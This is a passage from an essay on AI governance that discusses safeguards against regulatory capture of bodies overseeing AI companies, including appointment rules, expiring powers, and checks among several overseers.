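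*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which applies ideas from financial regulation to AI, recommends safeguards against both kinds of capture. It proposes cooling-off periods to prevent capture by large companies. To prevent abuse by the state, it proposes oversight boards, limits on what the overseer may use its reports for, and powers that expire unless lawmakers renew them. Expiry dates can also help companies, since one with friends in parliament only has to block a renewal to end the overseer's powers. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, wants mandatory disclosure of any order restricting a model, a right to challenge it in court, and possibly a power for Congress to override it.

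Appointment rules could prevent a single election from giving one party control of the whole body. A president, a legislature and a court could each choose some of the members, for terms that end in different years, and removing a member could require proof of misconduct. These rules work less well where one party controls all the appointing institutions. Limiting the body's powers helps even there, because a body that can only halt a model for a month is less worth capturing than one that can run it.

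The people who oversee the company still need oversight themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that "there is no last checker, only the next one". Several bodies that can reverse one another's decisions are safer than a single body at the top, but they need to depend on different people. Pakistan had a parliament, a president and a Supreme Court in November 2025, but the 27th Amendment became law five days after the cabinet approved it.
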